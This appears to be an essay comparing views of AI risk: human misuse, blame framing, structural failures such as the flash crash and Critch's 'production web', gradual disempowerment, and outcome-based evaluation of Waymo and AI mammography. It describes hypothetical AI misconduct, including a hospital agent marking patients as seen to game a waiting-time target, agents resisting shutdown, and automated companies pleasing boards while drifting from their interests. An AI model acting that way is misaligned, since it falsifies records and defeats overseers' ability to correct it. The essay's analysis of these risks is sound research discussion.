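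A modified version of Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment shows the difference. In the original, an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible plans well, understands its situation, and turns all the matter it can get, including people, into paperclips. In the modified version, the system is excellent at technical work but makes no long-term plans and does not understand how power would help it. A man who wants power takes charge of it. He divides his plan into steps the system can carry out, makes the strategic decisions himself, hides the operation from the authorities, and runs more copies of the system as his power grows. If he succeeds, everyone else permanently loses control of the future, which is an existential catastrophe even if he survives.

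Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent for this kind of danger. It had no goals or understanding of Iran, and was effective because people spent years on planning and intelligence work. An AI system could help such people with hacking, propaganda, research and many other tasks at once, and copying it would cost far less than building another weapon.

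The obvious objection is that the man and his machine together have all three of Carlsmith's properties. If so, the example only moves the agency to a larger system and leaves Carlsmith's argument intact. The three replies concern how people could prevent the catastrophe, how they could detect it, and how far it could scale.

Police, treaties and limits on access can stop a person from misusing an AI system, but preventing a system from developing dangerous goals is a technical problem that nobody has fully solved. Human misuse may also be easier to detect, because a person has to send instructions, move money and obtain computers, all of which can leave traces, while an AI agent could do its planning internally. A person also has time to direct only so many systems, a limit that autonomous agents don't have.

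The reply about prevention is the most persuasive, because it changes what a government should do. The other replies help the instrument view less. An intelligence agency that misused AI would be good at hiding its messages and might control the police who were supposed to find them. And if human attention limits the damage, autonomous agents are potentially the more dangerous of the two, as Carlsmith thought.

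The argument also gained urgency because AI was expected to become capable well before it could plan autonomously, which would make human misuse the earlier threat. That gap has narrowed now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks. Someone misusing AI could delegate much of the planning too, which makes misuse easier but also makes it harder to separate that person's agency from the machine's.

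### Whether talk of agents shifts the blame

Many defenders of the instrument view think that describing machines as agents is dangerous because it takes attention away from companies. Brookings objects to the phrase "AI makes a decision" because it merges two events, a program producing an output and a person or institution choosing to act on it. Saying that "the system decided" to refuse a loan makes responsibility seem less clear than saying that a bank set up, tested and used a model with known faults. Margaryan makes a related point about power, writing that when people describe agency as passing to machines, it is more accurate to say that it passes to those who design and control them.

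On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo told a meeting of AI scientists that "machines are tools, not persons". According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". *Agents Without Agency* adds that companies have a motive to persuade the public that their models are agents, since doing so may deflect blame from the companies themselves.

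Experiments have so far produced only weak evidence that the wording has this effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous home cure put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", while in the other it was a tool the company had designed, and the bad advice was its output. The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100. The agent wording lowered the company's responsibility in a statistical model that allowed for the students' experience with AI, but not in the plain averages, which were 72 with the agent wording and 69 with the tool wording.

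*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer wording. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings.

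To check whether a single sitting could change anyone's mind, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles about AI catastrophe. Those readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but they barely changed their views on how responsible users and developers are. Opinions about responsibility may therefore be hard to shift with any short text, though years of headlines could still have an effect. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, since its participants still held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a leading cause.

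Leo's warning about legal personhood does not depend on any of this. If a court let a company name its software as the defendant, the family could win and collect nothing, even if the public clearly blamed the company. Calling the software a "tool" can also shift blame from the developer to the customer who "misused" the product.

### When the system chooses the means

The main objection to the instrument view is that AI agents now choose means that no one specified. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* mentions several recent incidents in which systems took unauthorised actions. The hospital's four-hour agent might discover that the recorded wait ends when someone marks the patient as seen, and start marking patients as seen on arrival. This would serve the same purpose as a defeat device, but no engineer would have thought of it.

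Leo's encyclical concedes part of the difficulty when it describes current AI systems as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up the conditions for training and don't design every detail. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people cannot fairly be held responsible for machine behaviour they could not predict. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that there may not even be anyone available to hold responsible, since an agent could keep running after its owner dies or belong to someone hidden behind anonymous shell companies.

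People who hold this view reply that releasing such a system is itself a human choice. The hospital didn't choose the false records, but it chose to judge the agent by waiting times and to let it edit the records. It could have withheld that access or not used the agent at all. If nobody can predict what a system will do, people have reason to be cautious about releasing it, and the unpredictability does little to excuse them if they release it anyway. *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (NDTV, 2026) reproduces a post in which Leo makes a similar point, ranking a reliable system above a very powerful one whose consequences people can't adequately foresee or control.

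Holding people responsible for an AI agent's actions requires a way to trace those actions to human choices. A writer in Undark (2026) proposes an "answerability chain" that leads from an agent's action back to the person who authorised it. Investigators would ask who approved the agent's permissions, who could have prevented the action, and who must answer for it. For an agent with a dead or hidden owner, the chain would have to exist before release, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

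This view is a good guide to who should answer for the harm, but an assessor also has to estimate the harm in advance. An assessor who knows that the hospital's managers approved the agent still doesn't know whether it will falsify records. To judge whether a reasonable manager would have approved it, the assessor needs the same tests of its abilities and motives that people worried about AI agents would run.

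## The view that danger comes from groups and systems no one controls

Suppose five hospitals in one city all use the four-hour agent, and each agent may send ambulances elsewhere when its own emergency department is full. On most nights this works well, because other hospitals nearby have room. One winter night, flu patients fill all five departments. Each agent sends its ambulances on to the others, and a man with a burst appendix dies on the way to his fourth hospital.

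The five agents were doing what their hospitals had asked. The developer had tested its product, and managers had tried it out on their own hospital's records. An inspector would therefore find neither a machine with dangerous goals nor careless people. The tests missed the fault because they covered one hospital at a time, and it appears only when several hospitals respond to each other.

People who take the more sociological view of AI risk think many serious dangers are like this. They can agree that someone is to blame afterwards, perhaps a health ministry that never asked what would happen if every hospital bought the same product. Some formal results describe groups that choose harm although no member is responsible, but the view doesn't depend on them. They claim that an assessor could correctly approve every machine and every manager in the city without finding what killed the man.

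The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general reason to expect this. Some systems are both complex and tightly coupled, so a change in one part quickly forces changes in others. Small faults in such systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw, so Perrow called the resulting disasters "normal accidents". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the idea to AI and points out that such a disaster can happen even when each part seems to work as intended.

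### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American shares lost more than a trillion dollars in a few minutes, and most prices were back to normal within about half an hour. According to the official report by two American regulators, quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company set off the fall while trying to protect itself against a drop in the shares it owned. It used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. The program's target rate was 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

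That rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to a passage of the official report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, that volume allowed about 2,400 more sales, twelve times the number of contracts these traders had added.

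Other programs bought the cheap contracts and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. About 13 minutes after the selling began, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to correct a program, but the contract's price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, though. In the 20 minutes around the pause, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at the start of that period.

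Kirilenko and colleagues compared the high-frequency traders' second-by-second behaviour during the crash with their behaviour over the three days before, and found that these traders responded to price changes as they usually did. A safety test of their programs on 5 May would therefore have found nothing unusual. Slower traders who did similar work did change their behaviour, so not every part of the market was working normally.

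One person also broke the law that day. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, admitted placing huge sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push the price down. According to *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), an announcement by the CFTC, one of the two regulators, these orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders for the contract and contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. This weakens any claim that nobody was responsible. But Sarao successfully manipulated the same market on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014, and nothing comparable happened on the other days. Years before the confession, Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". That is still right if it means that no culprit was enough to cause the crash alone.

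### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), two computer scientists at Berkeley, give the flash crash as the real example of the first of their six types of AI risk. *TASRA* classifies any harm that AI does to society at large using up to five questions about the people who created the technology. A "no" determines the type, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example |
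|---|---|---|
| 1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating it? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms crash a market |
| 2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Fake hate speech, made to train a filter, leaks and people start using it |
| 3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant gets more approval when it makes users nervous, and so spreads distrust |
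| 4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system despite staff warnings that it may harm users |
| 5. Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI system for attacks |
| "Yes" to all five | 6. State weaponisation | A government uses AI in a civil war |

Engineers draw similar diagrams, called fault trees, to check that they have considered every way a machine could fail. Each question has only two answers, so every possible harm falls into one of the six types. A classification can easily cover every harm and still be useless. Critch and Russell note that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also leave nothing out. They chose questions about accountability because the answers suggest where to look for new risks and what sort of policy might help.

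Critch and Russell's first question has to separate out cases of diffuse responsibility because the later questions are about what the creators expected or intended. If hundreds of firms each built part of the technology, they may have had no common expectation or intention. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy missed such cases in an earlier classification because he assumed that a system's creators shared a single intention.

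That question is about the number of creators, but interaction can cause harm even when there is only one. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, a single team releases a chatbot that often advises people to distance themselves from whatever is stressing them. One person alone would probably ignore this advice. But more than half of young adults use the chatbot, so whole groups of friends get the same advice and leave their jobs and colleges together. This case falls under "bigger than expected" in the tree. The ambulance case would also fall under one of the later types if one company had made all five agents. An assessor who equated structural risk with Type 1 would therefore miss many of the harms this view is about.

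### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how such harms can persist. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever actor fills each role. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to stop that friend alone.

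The five hospitals are in a similar position. If one switches off its agent, the other four will send it their patients, and its managers will soon have a good reason to switch the agent back on.

Critch's main illustration is a fictional story called the production web. Software companies sell an AI assistant that advises managers so well that they let it run their staff directly. Another assistant takes over engineering. Companies that automate can make deals faster and sell more cheaply, so the rest must automate too or close. Mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing companies increasingly trade with each other, until together they can make everything they need without human work.

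For a long time people benefit, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines still serve people or merely keep them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies keep producing until they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and must then guard the trees.

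In other versions of the story, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers to digital currencies. The ending is the same because competition corrects any departure from it. A company that keeps people in charge loses business. If a country has strict rules, companies move to one with looser rules, and the first country then loosens its own to win them back.

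Competition between states can also produce war. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each threaten to destroy the other if they detect an attack, and a false alarm sets off a war that kills everyone. In one version a machine launches the weapons, and in the other human officers launch them because they have public orders to trust the machine's warning. Leaving the launch to people doesn't prevent the war, because the danger comes from the mutual threat.

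Critch concludes that people should build AI systems that care about human survival and make the competition less fierce. The second remedy needs agreements or rules that bind everyone, because a company that holds back alone will fall behind. One admirer of the post objects that its stories assume companies always make the most efficient choice. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may dislike a company with no people in it. This makes the production web look slower and less certain, though it doesn't remove the competitive pressure.

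### Whether aligned AI would prevent this

It is less clear why the companies' owners do so badly in these stories. Commenting on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how a company whose AI did what its owners wanted would end up spending its resources against their interests. Competition explains why the company would automate and reinvest as fast as its rivals, but not what happens to the proceeds. If oxygen were running out, an aligned company would work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners as other companies worked to build factories.

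Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can add up, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He also described how a well-aligned company could drift. At first the board meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them. The system may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but the board insists. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody manages to arrange an agreement.

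Christiano saw a standard case of misalignment in a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants. He also thought keeping human values would cost a company very little. He estimated that if one group reinvests 95% of its income while everyone else reinvests 99%, the group's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If everyone earns the same return, the fall is only about a third.) Another commenter, Carl Shulman, added that a handful of powerful governments and other actors could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would warn them before competition killed everyone. Critch answered that each step might be too small to alarm any government.

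Christiano is right that the production web needs misaligned AI at some point, so it isn't a danger wholly separate from the agents in it. But Critch gives a believable reason why owners would put up with misalignment they know about. Much depends on how hard it is to check whether a system is aligned. If a few people could check properly in a couple of days, a law could require every company to do so and none would lose by it. If checking gets much harder as systems become more capable, such a law would be of little use without better ways to align them.

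### How people could lose influence gradually

Even an AI system that served its owners perfectly might do nothing for anyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. These institutions also depend on people, which is easier to overlook. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people like because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work.

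Governments need people too. A state that lives on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did most of the work, paid for the state through taxes on their profits and staffed its security forces, these reasons to look after people would weaken together. People might keep the vote, but the state could more easily ignore or suppress them. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, this one doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

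Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. It needs less tax from its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it can more easily ignore ordinary people. The example supports the mechanism, but the outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden from the economy to the state. People could live well on the payments, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

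### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, so Jedlička thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

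Jedlička thinks that people could resist the technology they fear even before it exists. A "social singularity" would occur if the expectation of very powerful AI became strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern it. People who believe that AI will disempower them may act in time to prevent it, unlike people in a bank run, who can make a bank fail by withdrawing their money because they believe it will.

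This usefully corrects any forecast that treats the public as passive, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and strikes work because employers need the strikers, a need that AI would remove. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while companies and governments still depend on human work. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order.

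### What this view would measure

An assessor in the city with five hospitals would start by mapping how the hospitals' agents affect one another, as Chin recommends for any group of interacting AI agents. The assessor would then simulate a night when all five hospitals were full, and would also need to know whether one hospital could go back to human dispatchers without receiving the other hospitals' patients.

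For society as a whole, Critch and Russell want an institution to monitor how AI systems behave worldwide and keep checking whether people could still shut down or redirect the automated part of the economy. Companies would report their use of computing power much as they now report their use of money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws, which would give a rough sign of whether people can still understand those laws.

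Such figures would be hard to interpret. If labour's share of GDP fell to 20%, people might have lost their influence, or they might have retired early and kept firm control of their governments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but grants that placing a society on it requires value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. It also notes that people can depend on AI without losing power to it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment even within the armed forces, and warns that people might not notice the loss of control until they had already given up their authority.

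Researchers can measure effects on individuals more easily than effects on groups or systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real chatbot use and distinguishes them from mere deference, since taking a chatbot's advice isn't necessarily a problem. It suggests one link to the larger scenario, in which teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well. But a society could lose control of its economy even if none of its members had let a chatbot run their lives.

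The theory is also hard to refute, because the early stages of disempowerment could look like prosperity, with growing incomes and contented voters. With so little evidence, estimates of the risk can change a lot. In 2021 Critch gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. By 2024 he put the chance of a similar outcome at 50%.

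Economists could study the flash crash in detail because the exchange had recorded every trade and it was over within an hour, but gradual disempowerment could take decades. The best available test may be to compare countries as their governments come to rely on AI for revenue, administration and policing. If the governments that relied on it most kept treating their citizens as well as the others did, even when that was expensive, the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues propose would look much weaker than they think.

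## The view that only results count, compared with human results

A hospital can count deaths, though nobody has found a good way to count people who have lost their influence to machines. People who think that only results matter would judge the ranking system by its deaths. They would say the hospital should keep it, because there are 2 deaths a year under the AI system and 2.5 under the nurses, and a death is as bad for the person who dies whether a tired nurse or a faulty program caused it.

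Much of the case for judging only by results rests on deaths that nobody can trace to a decision. If the hospital goes back to its old arrangement because of the woman who died in the waiting room, about one more patient will die every two years. Her family know whom they lost and why, but those patients' families will never find out that the change caused the deaths. Anyone who prefers the nurses has to explain why these deaths matter less. People blame humans and machines differently for the same harm, but this doesn't change how many patients die.

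On this view, agency and responsibility matter only when they help to predict or reduce harm. An AI agent that resists being switched off is worse than one that doesn't, because it will probably hurt more people. Holding managers to account is worthwhile if it makes them more careful. The same standard applies to machines and people. If the ranking system killed one patient in 15,000, the hospital would have to get rid of it, however carefully everyone involved had behaved.

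Some road-safety officials already argue for judging driverless cars by results. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of American state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Adkins would judge the cars by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waiting for perfection also leads to deaths. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than holding them back for years to improve them.

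### Waymo's own figures

Driverless cars give this view its best evidence, because they do a job that millions of people also do, on the same streets, and the authorities keep records of crashes. By March 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven more than 220 million miles and had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, Quartz reported. Figures from Waymo now run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat:

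| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | about 93 | about 7 | −93% |

The most impressive percentage is based on the fewest crashes. There were three serious crashes where 58 were expected. The usual margin for chance puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%, and even 85% would be a large improvement.

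Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of the total distance people drive in the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out motorways and counts only passenger vehicles. Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo gives most weight to the human rate in the areas where its cars drive most. Quartz wrongly describes this as a comparison with people driving identical routes at the same time.

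It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each of them has crashed once in 100 miles. If a Waymo car also crashed once in 100 miles, comparing that with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous as a human driver when it was equally dangerous.

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles and reports the biggest improvement over human drivers at junctions, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

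### A count from outside the company

Critics wanted evidence that did not come from Waymo or its partners. In July 2026 some came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) had to account for a difference in how crashes are reported. Until mid-2025, companies had to tell the federal government about almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, but people often don't report even a crash that injures someone.

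Waymo handles the mismatch by raising the human figure for injury crashes to include the roughly 32% that are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues instead lower the driverless figure. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They kept 159 crashes, including the doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

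Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a range of 60% to 75% after allowing for chance. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, which means very little because Waymo had only two crashes there.

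Teoh and colleagues made their judgements independently of Waymo, but they relied on mileage supplied by Waymo and on crash descriptions written by the companies, nearly all partly redacted. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to include. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company failed to report the crash fully to the regulator. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence about Waymo but not necessarily about other companies, because a company with a worse record would have less reason to publish it.

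### Who hits whom, and who pays

Both analyses count it as a crash when someone rear-ends a Waymo car at a red light. For someone who judges strictly by results, this is correct. If the cars braked so abruptly that people kept driving into them, the injuries would be just as real, whoever was legally at fault. But someone who wants to know how well the car drives needs to separate the crashes it causes from those other people cause.

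Insurance claims come closer to doing that. In a liability claim, someone demands payment for a loss that they say the insured driver is legally responsible for, so a driver who is hit from behind at a red light doesn't normally face one. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo studied these claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises the results. There were nine claims for damaged property and two for injuries, which is 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. These reductions are larger than the 68% that Teoh and colleagues found for crashes of all kinds, as one would expect if other people cause most of the crashes that Waymo cars are in. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies cover different miles and not every injured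 person makes a claim.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (November 2026), Jang studied what driverless cars' crashes are like rather than how often they happen. (ADS stands for "automated driving system.") This method needs no mileage data, so it can include every company. In every rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group strike as often as they are struck, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.121, or about one strike for every eight times they were struck. Without Waymo it was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45.

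The ratio could make the cars look safer than they are if they are unusually easy to hit, for instance because they brake sharply. Jang found that in rear-end crashes the cars were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stopped at the moment of impact, which is some evidence against that explanation. Teoh and colleagues also estimated that Waymo cars were rear-ended at a rate 40% below that of human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes this could be chance.

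Jang's work also gives a reason to distrust the companies' crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striker in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striker in only 7 of them. The model had followed the companies' framing, even though it was told to use only the point of contact. Jang therefore based the main result on the recorded points of contact.

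Driverless cars also hurt fewer people partly because they often carry nobody. Just over half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66% of comparable human ones, but the driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap. The results-only view can count injuries avoided this way as a benefit, but they are not evidence that the cars drive well. A car that travels empty to its next customer also adds traffic that a private car would not.

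### Which people to compare with

Human drivers include people who are drunk, texting or racing each other. A common complaint is that they set too low a standard, as in the title of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average driver does not make a car safe. They distinguish between how people actually drive and how well they could drive, and consider both fair comparisons for a machine.

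A stricter comparison is hard to make. In simulations, Waymo tests its software against an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger. Researchers can't work out a crash rate for real drivers in that state because no one records how many miles they drive. There are no good public figures for taxi drivers either. When Swiss Re compared Waymo with people driving newer cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions in claims shrank only from 88% and 92% to 86% and 90%. On Teoh and colleagues' figures, a group of careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average to match Waymo. Some people may well drive that safely, but they can't replace all the other drivers in a city.

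The choice of place can substantially change the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The figures differ partly because Waymo looks at the busy streets its cars use and adds unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas and count only reported crashes. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method. A system with a smaller advantage could look safer than human drivers on one baseline and more dangerous on the other.

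Someone who cares only about results would compare a machine with whatever would have happened without it. Comparing a robotaxi with the average driver understates its benefit if the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, and overstates it if she would have taken the train, because the ride then replaces hardly any human driving. Robotaxis could also lead people to travel more. A fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes per mile would still reduce the total number of injury crashes as long as it drove fewer than five miles for every mile of human driving it replaced.

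Hospitals have the same problem, and their managers have an added temptation to lower the human standard. If an emergency department's managers cut the nursing staff before measuring the nurses' error rate, almost any system could meet the resulting standard. The fair comparison is with the best arrangement the hospital could realistically afford for the price of the system.

### Too few miles for rare disasters

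Deaths are rare enough that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful data on them. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. The Waymo cars had none, but a driver no safer than average would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record. Waymo acknowledges that its cars still haven't driven enough to test deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. It sensibly avoids reporting serious injuries alone, because a car that killed people it would otherwise have injured would then look safer.

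A self-driving fleet's past record may not describe its current software either. The population of human drivers changes slowly, but a software update can change every car in a fleet at once. As Jang writes in a paper on insurance, the Waymo software of mid-2023 is not the same risk as that of mid-2024. Only the miles driven since the last major update directly test the current version, and most of them come from a few cities without much snow. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes in four cities to model statistically how much weight an insurer should give one city's record rather than the average for all cities. The city's own record received a weight of 0.12 to 0.46, so in every case the insurer would have to rely more on experience from elsewhere.

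The results-only view is of limited use before a system is deployed. Road data can show that a driverless taxi is safer than human drivers in Phoenix, but not what an AI agent with new abilities will do in its first week. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate. In these cases, supporters of the view need the same tests of motives and abilities as everyone else.

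### A fairer comparison in medicine

Doctors can avoid many of the arguments about baselines by assigning patients at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. The trial covered 105,915 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Two radiologists read each scan for half of the women, as is usual. For the rest, an AI system helped to find cancers and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the scan. Because the women were assigned at random, neither group had easier scans.

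Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial's main measure was how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, often because the scan had missed it. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the safe conclusion is that the AI-supported method was no worse on this measure. The trial compared human teams with and without AI rather than a machine with a doctor, which is more useful for a hospital deciding how to run its screening.

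### Choosing for one person or for everyone

A harm rate combines thousands of decisions that people experience one at a time. The philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks this creates a difficulty, because a machine that isn't a moral agent chooses on somebody's behalf, and it is often unclear whose. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), she calls this the moral proxy problem. A driverless car could stand in for the person who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designer or regulator who decides how every car of that type will behave.

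Suppose an AI system dispatches ambulances, and two accidents happen when only one crew is free. If the crew goes to the first accident, it will certainly save one person. If it goes to the second, it has a 40% chance of saving three people and a 60% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 for the first accident and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the second. Designers of AI systems generally aim to maximise the expected value of whatever goal they set, so the system would send the crew to the second accident.

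Many human dispatchers would save one person for certain rather than take an even chance of saving three. Thoma, who uses a similar example, thinks that this choice would be neither irrational nor immoral. Most people would also take a certain £100 over an even chance of £300, but they can explain that choice by saying the first £100 is worth more to them than the next. A dispatcher can't say the same about lives, because the third person saved matters as much as the first, so the dispatcher is being cautious about risk itself. The standard theory of rational choice, as AI designers usually apply it, rules out this kind of caution, although some decision theorists would allow it.

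Now suppose that a designer has to settle 1,000 such choices in advance, and that each gamble succeeds or fails independently of the others. Always taking the safe option saves 1,000 people. Always gambling saves 1,200 on average, with a standard deviation of

3 × √(1,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 46

The gamble would save fewer than 1,000 lives only if it did more than four standard deviations worse than average, and the chance of that is less than one in 100,000. A designer who insisted on the safe option would give up about 200 lives to avoid that risk.

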